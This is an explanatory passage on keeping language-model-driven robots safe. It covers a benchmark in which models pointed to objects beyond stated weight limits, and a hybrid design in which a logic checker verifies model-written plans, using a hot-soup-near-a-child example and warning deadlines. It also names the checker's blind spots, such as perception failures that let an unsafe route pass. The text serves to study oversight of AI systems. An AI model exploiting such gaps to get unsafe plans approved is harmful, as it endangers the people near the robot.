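Making the rule more precise does not ensure that a language model will follow it. In another part of their benchmark, Jindal and colleagues gave models exact limits, such as that a robot could lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm and up to 20 with both. The models had to point to objects the robot could handle in a picture. They pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. One model was trained further on only 200 examples to list the objects and check each one before answering. Its violation rate fell below that of every major model tested.

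In a hybrid design, the language model proposes a plan, and an ordinary program checks it against rules written in logic before the robot moves. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how robots recognise and respond to risk, cites a paper on enforcing constraints this way, *Plug in the safety chip*.

Suppose a robot has to carry hot soup from the stove to the table, and a child is sitting beside the shortest route. The designer writes

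□¬(carrying_hot ∧ near_child)

which means that the robot must never be carrying something hot while it is near a child. The system then works as follows:

1. The language model writes a plan using a fixed list of actions: pick up the pan, go past the chair, put the pan on the table.
2. The checker works out what will be true after each action. After the first, carrying_hot is true. During the second, near_child is true as well.
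3. The formula is false at that point, so the checker rejects the plan and reports which action broke the rule.
4. The model receives this report and proposes another plan, such as going round the other side of the table.

This is much like Weld and Etzioni's violation test, except that a language model writes the plans and can suggest repairs nobody programmed. It also differs from *TrustAgent*, whose checker was itself a language model and could misread a rule. A correct program will reject every plan that breaks the formula in its model of the world, however persuasive the language model's justification is. That guarantee depends on the information the program receives, as do the proofs about the NAO's decision module, so if the vision system doesn't detect the child, the checker will approve the shortest route.

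Someone also has to define "near" and "hot", which is part of the work the language model seemed to remove. A designer could have a language model translate the First Law into formulas, but then the checker would enforce the model's interpretation of harm. The narrow rule about soup is easy to check but doesn't cover the pill in the child's mouth.

The inaction clause needs a formula that requires something to happen:

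□(in_danger → ◇warned)

Here ◇ means "at some later time", so the robot must eventually warn anyone in danger, but the formula allows the warning to come after the person has fallen. The designer has to add a deadline, such as two seconds, and the model has to produce an acceptable plan before then. The checker can reject a plan that leaves out the warning, but it can't write a better one. If the model is slow or keeps proposing bad plans, the robot needs a prepared response that doesn't depend on the model, such as shouting "Stop!"

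The checker also needs a value for "in_danger", which depends on where the person is going, so it has to repeat the check as the person moves. A program can do this many times a second, far more often than a language model can answer, but if the person changes direction late, the robot may still be too far away to help.
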